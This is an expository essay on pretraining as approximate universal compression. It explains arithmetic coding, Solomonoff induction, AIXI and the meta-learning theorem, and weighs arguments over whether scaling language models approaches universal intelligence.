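# Pretraining as Approximate Universal Compression, and Whether Scale Leads Toward Universal Intelligence

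## Compression, prediction and the universal predictor

Pretraining is the first stage in making a large language model. A neural network, which is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, takes in text split into short pieces called tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Any grammar or arithmetic the network has learned by the end of pretraining comes from this procedure alone.

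The procedure has an exact counterpart in data compression, which stores a file in fewer bits so that a program can restore the original perfectly. Better predictions produce shorter files. Compression leads to algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. That theory includes an ideal predictor, which the American researcher Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, and an ideal agent built on it, AIXI. No computer can run either. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes pretraining as a resource-bounded approximation of the ideal predictor that improves with scale. Critics reply that next-token training only fits the statistics of its data, or that Solomonoff's predictor is the wrong ideal. Much of the dispute depends on a few definitions and very short proofs.

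### How a predictor becomes a compressor

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same predictor, and the sender wants to transmit a message in as few bits as possible. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, does this by encoding the whole message as a single number between 0 and 1.

The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into slices, one for each possible first symbol, with widths equal to the predictor's probabilities. It keeps the slice for the symbol that occurs, then divides that slice using the predictor's probabilities for the second symbol given the first, and so on to the end of the message. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) works through the message "AIXI". The predictor gives A a probability of 0.45, so the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. Given A, the letter I has a probability of 0.6, and its slice runs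 from 0.09 to 0.36, a width of 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. If the message stopped there, the three bits 001 would be enough, because they stand for the interval from 0.125 to 0.25, which lies wholly inside that slice. The remaining letters narrow the interval further, and the full message takes seven bits, 0101010. The receiver runs the same predictor, finds that the bits, read as a binary fraction, fall in A's slice, and decodes the remaining letters the same way.

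The final interval's width is the product of all the conditional probabilities, which is the probability p(x) of the whole message x. A string of k bits represents an interval of width 2^−k, and any interval of width p contains a binary interval at least a quarter as wide. The code is therefore never more than two bits longer than −log₂ p(x). This overhead applies once to the whole message, not to each symbol. Rounding on real computers adds a small error. *Lossless Compression* (2025), a benchmark for time-series models, puts the total overhead of a well-made coder at typically under two bits per sequence.

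Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the length of the file splits into one term per symbol:

$$-\log_2 p(x_{1:n}) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here x_{<t} is everything before x_t. The sum on the right is the predictor's *log-loss*. A symbol adds one bit to it if the predictor gave that symbol a probability of 1/2, ten bits if the probability was 1/1,024, and nothing if it was 1.

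Pretraining minimises this same log-loss, which is why Delétang and colleagues describe the standard training recipe as a "maximum-compression objective". Engineers routinely use this equivalence between loss and code length. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) scores language models by the ideal code length they assign to a text. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) notes that a model's compression rate can be calculated from its loss without running an encoder. The two quantities differ only in units. Code length is measured in bits, while training software usually takes natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats. One bit equals ln 2, or about 0.693, nats.

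Any compressor can also be used as a predictor, though usually a poor one. For example, if adding an "e" to a text lengthens the file compressed by gzip, a common file compressor, by three bits, and adding a "q" lengthens it by nine, then gzip implicitly gives "e" a probability of about 2^−3 and "q" a probability of about 2^−9, before rescaling to make all the probabilities sum to one.

The code length −log₂ p(x) leaves out the bits needed to send the predictor, which the receiver also needs to decode the text. These bits hardly matter when comparing two models on the same text, and *Uncheatable Eval* deliberately excludes them, but they matter a great deal when asking whether a trained network is a *short* description of anything.

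### Entropy, and the price of a wrong model

Consider a bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time. With a predictor that uses the right probabilities, each head takes 0.152 bits and each tail takes 3.32 bits, for an average of 0.469 bits per flip. This average is the *entropy* of the coin. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that no code has a lower average length than the entropy of the source, which limits how short the file can get on average.

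A predictor that treats the coin as fair uses exactly one bit per flip. The excess, 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, is the *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* between the bent coin and the fair one, which is the expected number of extra bits needed to encode data from one distribution with a code built for another. Over 1,000 flips, the correct model uses about 469 bits, compared with 1,000 for the fair-coin model.

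For a source μ and a predictor q, in general,

$$\text{expected log-loss} \;=\; \text{entropy of } \mu \;+\; D_{KL}(\mu \,\|\, q).$$

Training can reduce only the KL term, not the entropy. The KL term is zero when the predictor matches the source and positive otherwise. When a language model's loss stops falling, the model may have run out of capacity or may have reached the entropy of the text, and the loss curve alone is not enough to tell which. The KL divergence is infinite when q gives zero probability to something that μ can produce. A distribution's *support* is the set of sources or sequences to which it gives more than zero probability, and nearly every guarantee in this field requires the true source or sequence to be in it.

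### Predicting with many hypotheses at once

In practice the true source is unknown. A *Bayesian mixture* deals with this by predicting with a whole list of candidate sources together. Each candidate ν gets a prior weight w(ν), the weights sum to at most one, and the mixture gives a sequence x the weighted average of the candidates' probabilities:

$$\xi(x) \;=\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$$

Suppose a mixture has two candidates, a fair coin and the 90% coin, each with a weight of one half. Five heads in a row have a probability of 0.031 under the fair coin and 0.590 under the 90% coin. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the probability of the data under that candidate and rescales, which raises the 90% coin's weight from 50% to 95%. The mixture averages both candidates' predictions by weight instead of relying on one, so its probability for a sixth head is 0.88, already close to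 0.9.

What does the uncertainty cost? The proof takes two lines. Every term in the sum is at least zero, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, including the term that belongs to the true source μ:

$$\xi(x) \;\ge\; w(\mu)\,\mu(x)$$

Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu(x) \;+\; \log_2 \frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

The left side is the log-loss of the mixture. The first term on the right is the log-loss of a predictor that used the true source from the start. The difference between the two is the *regret*, and it never exceeds log₂(1/w(μ)). If the true source has a prior weight of 2^−10, the total regret is therefore at most 10 bits, however long the sequence is. In the coin example, the bound is one bit, and the regret after the five heads is 0.93 bits.

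This inequality holds for every sequence, not just on average. Averaging it over sequences drawn from μ gives the form that most papers use. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* derives this form in a few steps, showing that the expected KL divergences between the true next-symbol probabilities and the mixture's sum to at most ln(1/w(μ)) nats over all time steps. Since the sum is finite, its terms must tend to zero, so the mixture's predictions converge to the true ones.

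The bound grows slowly with the number of hypotheses. With equal weights on 1,024 candidates, the regret is at most 10 bits, and with a million candidates it is at most about 20. A source with zero weight has no bound. Mixtures over a continuum fall between these cases. If every possible bias of a coin gets the same prior density, the mixture reduces to a formula that Pierre-Simon Laplace found: after s heads in n flips, the probability of another head is (s + 1)/(n + 2). No individual bias has a positive weight here, so the constant bound does not apply, and the regret grows with the logarithm of n. After 1,000 straight heads, the regret relative to a predictor that assumed a two-headed coin from the start is log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits, which is only about 0.01 bits per flip.

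None of this determines which candidates belong on the list or how to weight them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) discusses two old pieces of advice. Epicurus taught that one should keep every theory consistent with the evidence. But if a watch shows one o'clock, the evidence is also consistent with it being three o'clock and the watch being two hours slow, and someone who gave all such theories equal credence couldn't use the watch to tell the time. William of Ockham advised preferring the simpler theory. Combining the two in a formula requires a measure of simplicity that applies to any hypothesis.

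### Kolmogorov complexity

Compare a number that consists of one thousand 9s with a thousand-digit number drawn at random. Written out, they are equally long. Yet a one-line program with a loop prints the 9s, while the shortest program for a typical random number has to contain the number itself. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object x, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length in bits of the shortest program p that outputs x on a chosen universal machine U, a computer that can run any program:

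$$K(x) \;=\; \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Most strings are complex. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Compression works on real files only because real files are unusual. By the same count, no compressor, neural or otherwise, can shorten every string.

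The definition depends on the machine U, in the way that the length of a program depends on the programming language. The *invariance theorem* limits the damage. If V is another universal machine, then there is an interpreter for V that runs on U, and any program for V will run on U with that interpreter placed in front of it. Hence

$$K_U(x) \;\le\; K_V(x) + c,$$

where c is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on x. If the interpreters in both directions take 50,000 bits, the two machines never disagree by more than 50,000 bits about the complexity of anything. For a string of a trillion bits that is negligible. For a string of 200 bits the theorem guarantees nothing useful, and for any string at all, however irregular, one can construct a perverse machine on which its complexity is 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* sets such machines aside as unnatural while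 conceding that no rigorous definition of "natural" exists, a gap that opponents of the whole approach exploit.

### The Solomonoff predictor

Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, recalls that Kolmogorov complexity was in fact a side product of Solomonoff's work on induction. Solomonoff wanted a single prior that could stand in for any computable prior with almost the same resulting predictions. His answer was to put every program on the list and to give a program of length ℓ the weight 2^−ℓ. The probability of a sequence x is then

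$$M(x) \;=\; \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum runs over all programs whose output begins with x. (The technical definition counts each program only once and ignores any idle bits at its end, which keeps the total from exceeding one.) There is a more physical way to picture this. Flip a fair coin for each bit of a program and feed the result to the machine. The chance of hitting a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^−ℓ, so M(x) is the probability that a computer fed with pure noise prints something that starts with x. Short programs dominate without anyone having asked for simplicity.

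The predicted probability that symbol a follows x is M(xa)/M(x). Suppose the machine has printed "01" fifty times and only two programs fit that output. One is 20 bits long and prints "01" forever. The other is 30 bits long and prints "01" fifty times, then prints 1s forever. The shorter program has 2^10 times the weight of the longer one, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 1,024/1,025. If a 1 appears instead, only the longer program still fits, so it determines the next prediction.

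These programs are deterministic, but a mixture of them can still give probabilistic predictions. For example, someone who is 60% sure that a cat is behind the left door rather than the right is averaging over two possibilities, each of which puts the cat in a definite place. Similarly, M equals, up to a constant factor, a Bayesian mixture over all computable probability distributions in which a source μ has weight 2^−K(μ). The regret bound above therefore applies with log₂(1/w(μ)) = K(μ), so the Solomonoff predictor's total extra log-loss on any computable source is at most about the length in bits of the shortest program for that source.

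The best-known version of this result concerns squared errors. For any computable source μ,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{a} \big(M(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \;\le\; K(\mu)\ln 2$$

Some statements of this bound add a constant that depends on the machine. The bound on squared error follows from the regret bound because the summed squared difference between two distributions is never larger than their KL divergence in nats, and ln 2 converts K from bits to nats. If the source has a complexity of 1,000 bits (125 bytes), the total expected squared error over an endless sequence is at most 1,000 × 0.693, or about 693. For a sequence of 0s and 1s, each step at which the predictor's probabilities are off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02 to that total, so the expected number of such steps is below about 34,700.

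The explanation is even simpler when the source is deterministic. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an N-bit program that produces an endless stream, such as a fluid simulation. If the Solomonoff predictor guesses each bit in turn, it makes fewer than N mistakes in total. Whenever it guesses wrong, the bit that occurred had at most half of the remaining probability, so M(x) falls by at least half. But M(x) always stays above 2^−N, because the true program alone contributes that much and other programs also fit the stream.

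The bound limits the total error but not when the errors happen. A source could behave simply for a million steps and only then become complicated. A sharper result bounds future errors by replacing K(μ) with the complexity of μ given the data so far, plus a small term for the position in the sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* illustrates this with a stream that repeats one image with a complexity of about a million bits. The original bound allows a total error of roughly 693,000. After the image has appeared once, a tiny program that prints it again can describe the rest of the stream, so the bound on all future errors drops to almost nothing.

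No program can compute M exactly, because that would require knowing, for every program, whether its output will ever begin with x. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can tell which are which. We can still approximate M from below by running every program of up to L bits for s steps, adding up the weights of those whose output already begins with x, and then raising L and s. The total never falls, and Grau-Moya and colleagues use the fact that M is its limit, but we can't tell at any stage how far the total is from that limit. The next-symbol probability is harder to approximate because it is a ratio of two such totals, so the estimate can go up or down whenever a slow program finally prints something. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015)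 proves that this probability can't be approximated from below. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) lists it as "limit computable", which means that some procedure eventually converges to it but gives no bound on the error of the current estimate.

### From predicting to acting

A predictor has no goals. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in the early 2000s, adds them. An agent and an environment take turns. In each cycle k the agent issues an action a_k, and the environment returns an observation o_k and a numerical reward r_k, for example +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing it and 0 at all other times. The agent's lifetime ends at cycle m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

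$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's idea again, except that each program q is now a possible environment that takes actions as input, and only programs that reproduce the whole history count. The bracket is the reward still to come. The alternating maxima and sums search through possible futures much as a chess program does, but AIXI averages over the environment's replies, while a chess program assumes the worst one. AIXI therefore takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all computable environments that fit the past, giving simpler environments more weight. Like M, it is not computable.

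The *Legg–Hutter score* turns the same ingredients into a measure of intelligence for any agent π. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines it as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) \;=\; \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where μ runs over all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and V is the total reward that π can expect in μ. One such environment might toss two coins in each round and reward a correct guess at the number of heads. The weights fall off steeply. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts about a million times as much as one with 30. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, therefore gets a very low score, because chess is a fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the simple ones. A crude agent that merely keeps a table of which actions led to reward ranks above it.

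AIXI provably achieves the highest possible score on the measure in *Universal Intelligence*, which rates agents by simplicity-weighted reward. This is not independent evidence that AIXI is the most intelligent possible agent, because, as the paper explains, the measure derives from an ordering of agents designed to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score therefore follows almost directly from the choice of measure, so the theorem is a weak argument for anyone who doubts that simplicity-weighted reward is a good account of intelligence.

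### Learning in the weights and learning in the context

A neural network might resemble Solomonoff induction in two different places, and writers do not always make clear which they mean.

In training, the data is the entire corpus, and the finished weights act as a program found for it. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) expresses this as a two-part code, in which the total description of the data consists of the bits that describe the model plus the log-loss of the data under the model. Suppose a network has a billion weights of two bytes each, or two gigabytes in all. If it compresses a 1,000-gigabyte corpus to 150 gigabytes, the full description, including the weights, is 152 gigabytes. If the corpus is only one gigabyte, the full description is larger than the original because the weights alone take up two gigabytes.

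The sender can shorten the message by not transmitting the weights. Sender and receiver start from the same untrained network and the same training script. The receiver decodes the first batch of text, trains on it to get the same updated network as the sender, and uses that network to decode the second batch. The total length is the script plus the log-loss that accumulates during training, so it depends on how fast the network learns rather than how large it is. Delétang and colleagues call this the online setting. Under either method, the question is whether training tends to find short programs for the corpus. Training also resembles M only partly, since it ends with one set of weights, while M keeps every program that fits.

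The other place is the context, the text given to a trained network as input. The weights no longer change, but as the network reads a new sequence, its activations change with each symbol and its predictions for that sequence improve. Delétang and colleagues call this offline compression.

A network can adapt to a new sequence without changing its weights. Suppose that each training sequence comes from a different coin and that the coins' biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. No single bias predicts all the sequences well, so the predictor with the lowest expected log-loss is the mixture over all biases. After s heads in n flips, this mixture gives the next head a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's formula. If the network can represent the mixture and training finds it, the network will give the next head a probability of 8/12 after seven heads in ten flips of a new coin,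 and almost exactly 0.70 after 700 heads in 1,000. Its weights encode a rule for learning about coins, and the learning itself takes place in the activations. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, call this kind of prediction *amortised* because the work of Bayesian updating is done once, during training, and the network can then carry out the updating in a single pass.

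In this context, the prior is the make-up of the training data. If one training sequence in 1,000 came from a certain source, a network that matches the mixture has at most about 10 bits of regret on a new sequence from that source. This bound does not apply to sources absent from the training data.

A network that predicts well in context may not compress its training corpus well, and vice versa. Laplace's formula fits in a line of code, but a network that reproduces it perfectly may need thousands of weights. Its Bayesian predictions in context would be excellent, but it would be a needlessly long program for its corpus. A network could also compress its corpus well by storing many facts, yet adapt badly to a sequence unlike anything in it. The theory that Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues review covers only prediction in context. It describes the network at the end of an ideal training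 run, but not how training gets there.

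## The case that pretraining approaches universal prediction

The Solomonoff predictor averages over every program that fits the data so far. Some researchers think that a large pretrained network approximates this average, and that the approximation improves as networks grow and their training data become more varied. In the review *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein and colleagues conclude that such networks are best understood as amortised Bayesian predictors that approximate Solomonoff induction, not as "mere engines for statistical matching". Their argument starts from a theorem in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which identifies the predictor that perfect log-loss training would produce.

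### Why log-loss leads to a Bayesian mixture

The theorem concerns a training scheme called memory-based meta-learning. A *task* here is any source of sequences, such as a coin with a particular bias. In each round, the trainer clears the network's memory of earlier sequences, draws a task τ with probability ψ(τ), and draws a sequence x from that task. The trainer then gives the network x, without τ, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the log-loss on x.

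Write π(x) for the probability that the network gives to the whole sequence. Its expected log-loss is

$$L(\pi) \;=\; \sum_{\tau}\psi(\tau)\sum_{x}P(x\mid\tau)\,\big[-\log_2 \pi(x)\big]$$

The bracket does not depend on τ, because the network has no access to τ. We can therefore sum over the tasks first:

$$L(\pi) \;=\; \sum_{x}\xi(x)\,\big[-\log_2 \pi(x)\big], \qquad \xi(x)=\sum_{\tau}\psi(\tau)\,P(x\mid\tau)$$

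Here ξ is a Bayesian mixture over the tasks, and its prior weights are the frequencies with which the tasks turn up in training. Expected log-loss always splits into an entropy and a KL divergence, so

$$L(\pi) \;=\; H(\xi) \;+\; D_{KL}(\xi\,\|\,\pi)$$

The entropy H(ξ) is the same for every network. The KL divergence is zero if π equals ξ and positive otherwise, so the mixture is the only predictor with the lowest possible loss. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives this compact form of the derivation.

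Written one symbol at a time, the mixture predicts

$$\xi(x_n\mid x_{<n}) \;=\; \sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid x_{<n})\,P(x_n\mid x_{<n},\tau)$$

The first factor is the posterior probability of each task given the sequence so far. So a network at the optimum, even with its weights fixed, makes the same predictions as a statistician who starts with the prior ψ and applies Bayes' rule after every symbol.

The theorem specifies what the network predicts but not how it computes those predictions. Researchers have found that some transformers, the type of network behind most language models, carry out something like gradient descent on the examples in their context. The 2026 review by Genewein and colleagues treats this as compatible with the Bayesian account, since that account allows any internal algorithm that predicts well on some of the training tasks.

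### A bag with two coins

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. For each training sequence, the trainer picks a coin at random and flips it repeatedly. What should the network predict after a first head?

In 1,000 training sequences, half from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and half from one that lands heads 20% of the time, about 500 start with a head. About 400 of these come from the 80% coin and 100 from the 20% coin. The second flip is also a head in about 320 of the 400 and 20 of the 100, which makes 340 out of 500, or 68%. Bayes' rule gives the same number. After one head, the 80% coin has a posterior probability of 0.8, so the probability of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A network that matches how often a head follows a head in its training data therefore makes the Bayesian prediction,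 even though its training code doesn't include Bayes' rule.

Any prediction other than the mixture's 68% requires extra bits on average. On the second flip, a predictor that ignores the first flip and stays at 50% uses an average of 0.096 bits more than the mixture. One that predicts 80%, as if the coin were certain to be the 80% one, uses 0.058 bits more. Training pushes both towards 68%.

Counting works for two flips but not for a hundred, because there are 2^100 possible sequences of that length and a long context will almost never have occurred in training. The network needs a rule that covers new sequences, and in this example the rule is short. After h heads and t tails, the odds in favour of the 80% coin are 4^(h−t) to 1. After six heads and four tails they are 16 to 1, and the mixture predicts a head with probability 0.765. A network could compute this prediction by keeping track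 of a single number, heads minus tails.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to a real network only if two conditions hold. Some setting of the network's weights must produce the mixture ξ (*realisability*), and training must find that setting (*convergence*). Grau-Moya and colleagues, who apply the theorem to the Solomonoff predictor, call these assumptions "unrealistic" and add that the result follows from them tautologically. The theorem identifies the target of training but does not guarantee that any actual training run comes near it.

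The derivation also assumes an endless supply of fresh sequences, and a fixed data set has a different optimum. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that the predictor with the lowest loss on a finite sample is the one that reproduces the sample's own frequencies. With 1,000 stored sequences of 100 flips each, a predictor that memorised them all would have a loss of about 10 bits per training sequence, since log₂ 1,000 is about 10, while the two-coin mixture would have a loss of about 73. But the memorising predictor would almost certainly assign a new sequence a probability of zero, making its loss infinite. One remedy is to repeat little of the data. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model GPT-3 on the equivalent of about half a pass through its text, according to Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. As long as each batch is new, its loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, which memorising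 old batches does not lower.

If the conditions hold, the Bayesian account also predicts what a network will be unable to do. In their 2025 experiments, Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on coins of every possible bias, then looked for a *prefix*, a short input placed before the sequence, that would make the network predict optimally for a new target. A prefix of six tuned vectors worked for a single 20% coin, but no prefix was enough for an even mixture of a 20% and an 80% coin, although both coins lay within the training range. More evidence narrows the network's posterior to a single bias, so it cannot produce two separate peaks. Changing the weights could fix this because it changes the prior.

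The theorem can apply to a language model trained on web text even though nobody draws the tasks from a list, because the loss can be computed without identifying them. Each document came from some process, perhaps a tax lawyer drafting a clause or a program writing a log file, and the network trains on the resulting mixture whether or not anyone can name its parts. But this weakens the interpretation that the network infers the tasks, since a distribution over texts can be split into sources in many different ways and the loss does not favour one of them. The experimenter knows the tasks when the data are coin flips, but Genewein and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 review that for internet text a definition of "task" "remains elusive". The theorem alone therefore establishes that a perfect language model would match the distribution of its training text. Concluding that it also infers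 the algorithms behind the text requires a further claim about what the text contains.

### From the theorem to an argument about scale

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, combines the theorem with the theory of AIXI in an argument about how far the current approach could go. The list below gives the argument's premises and the later sections that examine each one.

1. Minimising log-loss over sequences from many sources yields a Bayesian mixture over those sources. ("The case that next-token training is only statistical fitting" disputes how much this means, and "What tests of trained language models show" compares it with real models.)
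2. Sufficiently rich data make that mixture nearly universal. ("Can networks learn a universal predictor from data?" covers the evidence, and "The case that universal induction is the wrong ideal" questions the goal.)
3. More capacity and better optimisation close the approximation gap between the network and the mixture. ("Does training favour short programs?", "Do the guarantees survive approximation?" and "Is there a ceiling in computation, architecture, data or cost?")
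4. Planning on top of a nearly universal predictor yields a general agent. ("Does better prediction make a more intelligent agent?")
5. Therefore no theoretical barrier is known between today's methods and superintelligence. ("What the theory supports about scaling.")

The argument depends mostly on the step from a mixture to a *universal* mixture. The Solomonoff predictor is a Bayesian mixture whose tasks are programs, so a perfect network trained on the output of random programs would become the Solomonoff predictor. Web text is not the output of random programs, but the 2026 review by Genewein and colleagues describes pretraining on code, mathematics and literature as training on a "highly biased but approximately universal distribution". Part of the justification is a theorem by Grau-Moya and colleagues that one can favour some programs over others almost arbitrarily and still get a universal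 predictor, provided that every finite program keeps a nonzero probability.

Human text does not meet that proviso, and the review acknowledges that even vast human data sets leave out the outputs of many programs. Pretraining on such text is therefore universal only to some unknown degree. The review lists as an open question how a data set's algorithmic diversity affects the learned prior. If a kind of source appears in the data, the regret bound applies, and a perfect network would need only a few extra bits to recognise it. For a source unlike anything in the data, the argument depends on the network building a model of it from parts learned elsewhere, which the theorem does not cover.

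*The Scaling Hypothesis* gives an informal argument for why predicting text could teach a network algorithms, using arithmetic as the example. If a network sees only a few sums, storing the answers may take less room than storing a procedure for addition, but the table of answers outgrows the procedure as the number of sums increases. There are about 8 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers. At about 17 bits per answer, a full table would take about 17 gigabytes, while a program that adds any two of them fits in a few lines. Past some point, the essay argues, the simplest model that predicts the sums accurately is arithmetic itself. The same would apply to anything that follows a rule and that people write down often enough, such as chess notation or the syntax of a programming language. This explains why an algorithm would be the more compact solution, but it assumes that training tends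 to find compact solutions.

Genewein and colleagues (2025) write that as models improve they get "closer and closer to the Bayesian ideal". Given the equation for the loss, this is true almost by definition. The entropy term is fixed, so any fall in a model's expected loss is an equal fall in its KL divergence from the mixture. The evidence that larger models will have lower loss comes from experiments, not from the equation. *From AGI to ASI* cites findings that performance often improves with parameters, data and compute along approximate power laws, but adds that such simple laws sometimes break down. The 2026 review attributes the approximation gap to limited capacity, limited data and imperfect optimisation. It describes the gap as "still large today" and predicts that it will shrink as networks grow but never reach zero.

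AIXI combines a universal predictor with a search over possible futures, so the DeepMind report suggests adding explicit planning and decision-making to a pretrained model. The report leaves open whether today's agent software comes close to this, or whether models learn to plan implicitly when developers train them with rewards.

### How the idea reached the AI companies

Marcus Hutter, who introduced AIXI, was promoting compression as a route to AI long before large language models existed. In 2006 he launched a 50,000-euro prize for the lossless compression of human knowledge, as the Lex Fridman Podcast's interview *Marcus Hutter* recounts. Entrants compete to compress a fixed sample of English Wikipedia, and their payment depends on how much they shrink it. The reasoning is that a program must capture some of what an encyclopaedia is about in order to predict it well.

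Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the connection to neural networks in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. According to the transcript in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, he began by asking why *unsupervised* learning, which uses data without labels or instructions, should help with the tasks users care about. A network trained this way optimises one objective, such as predicting text, while its users want it to do something else, such as translate.

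Sutskever's answer is to consider compressing two files together, X containing the unlabelled data and Y containing the task. A good compressor should do at least as well on the joined files as on each separately. Any saving comes from structure the files share, so it measures how much X helps with Y. The ideal compressor is the shortest program that outputs the data. As in the invariance theorem, it can do worse than another compressor by at most the length of that compressor's code. A learner that compressed this well could be sure it had extracted nearly everything useful in X, even if X was random noise and there was nothing to extract.

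No computer can find the shortest program in general, so Sutskever proposed neural networks as an approximation. A network with many layers is a small computer with limited memory and steps, and training searches over the programs it can run. Larger networks can run more programs, so they should approximate the ideal compressor better. He qualified this argument with "if you squint hard enough", and conceded that the behaviour of GPT models can be explained without it, since a model of web text could learn which text tends to follow which.

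For more direct support, he pointed to a 2020 OpenAI experiment with images. The researchers trained transformers to predict the next pixel, then tested whether a linear classifier could recognise objects from the models' internal activations. The classifier was more accurate when it used activations from models that predicted pixels better. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the approach nearly matched the best unsupervised methods of the time. The result fits the compression account, but also other explanations in which predicting pixels happens to require features useful for recognition.

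Two years later the same idea came up in OpenAI's recorded discussion of how it had trained GPT-4.5, then its largest model. Zach Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) opens with an exchange in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asks why unsupervised learning works. The researcher Dan Selsam replies "Compression", then names Solomonoff induction as the ideal intelligence. In the excerpts on the page *GPT-4.5*, the explanation is that pretraining approximates this ideal by compressing, which amounts to searching for the shortest program behind everything people have recorded so far. The team also used compression to check whether a model had become more intelligent, measuring how well it compressed text outside its training data. They preferred to test on OpenAI's internal code, which they knew was not on the internet, so the model could not have memorised it.

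Sutskever, Selsam and Furman all address learning in the weights, while the 2019 theorem is about learning in context. Furman's hypothesis is that deep learning succeeds because it performs a workable form of *program synthesis*, a search for simple algorithms, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. Evidence for the theorem's account of prediction in context is therefore not automatically evidence for this hypothesis.

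### No known barrier, no barrier, and success

Supporters often draw a weaker conclusion from these arguments than readers do. The claim that no barrier is known differs from the claim that no barrier exists, and both differ from the forecast that scaling will work.

Based on what is currently known, *From AGI to ASI* finds "non-trivial arguments" that the current paradigm could reach superintelligence "without fundamental theoretical blockers", but calls those arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". The report's definition of the paradigm goes beyond pretraining to include research on continual learning (learning after deployment) and on agents with general world models. It lists continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning among the practical weaknesses of today's models, and it allows that fundamental shortcomings may become apparent in the near future. A single impossibility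 theorem about networks of this kind would overturn the claim that there are no fundamental theoretical blockers.

Furman argues that if deep learning implements something like Solomonoff induction, we should by default expect scaling to keep bringing progress, because there is "no in-principle reason to expect a hard ceiling". Furman grants that inefficiency, data shortages or other practical problems could still get in the way. The premise remains a hypothesis, and Furman accepts that the evidence so far does not establish that training is consistently biased towards simplicity.

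To show that no barrier exists, someone would have to prove that a sequence of finite networks, data sets and training runs gets arbitrarily close to the universal predictor. The existing theorem proves this only by assuming that the networks can represent their targets and that training finds them, and much of the dispute is about whether those assumptions hold. Any single network has a limit. Genewein and colleagues note in their 2026 review that even very large transformers have a bounded context and are not algorithmically universal. This does not settle whether scaling has a limit, because a growing family of networks can have none even if every member does. For example, each computable approximation to the Solomonoff predictor only considers programs up to some maximum length, but the sequence of approximations converges to the ideal.

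Even a proof that no barrier exists would not show that scaling will work. Some existing algorithms approximate AIXI and provably improve with more computation, with no ceiling short of AIXI itself. But they are nearly useless because, as the DeepMind report explains, brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for each further step in intelligence. A forecast about scaling therefore depends on how quickly models improve with more resources and how much those resources cost. In the GPT-4.5 discussion, OpenAI's staff said they were limited by data more than by computation in some respects, and expected a series of gains in data efficiency to make up the difference. They thought it "a little foolish" to predict walls without a reason. The annotator of the excerpts in *GPT-4.5* judged that the model's abilities did not justify its price, which was 15 times GPT-4o's per input token.

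Scaling could produce superintelligence even if a barrier keeps it from approaching universal intelligence. The DeepMind report defines superintelligence as outperforming large groups of human experts at virtually every task, which is far short of AIXI. A ceiling between the two would refute the claim that scaling approaches universal intelligence, but it might make no practical difference for a long time.

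Sutskever has since become more doubtful about scale. In a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), he described a move "from the age of scaling to the age of research" and said that current models generalise "dramatically worse than people". This judgement about current methods is consistent with his 2023 argument, which never specified how large a network would have to be.

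## The case that next-token training is only statistical fitting

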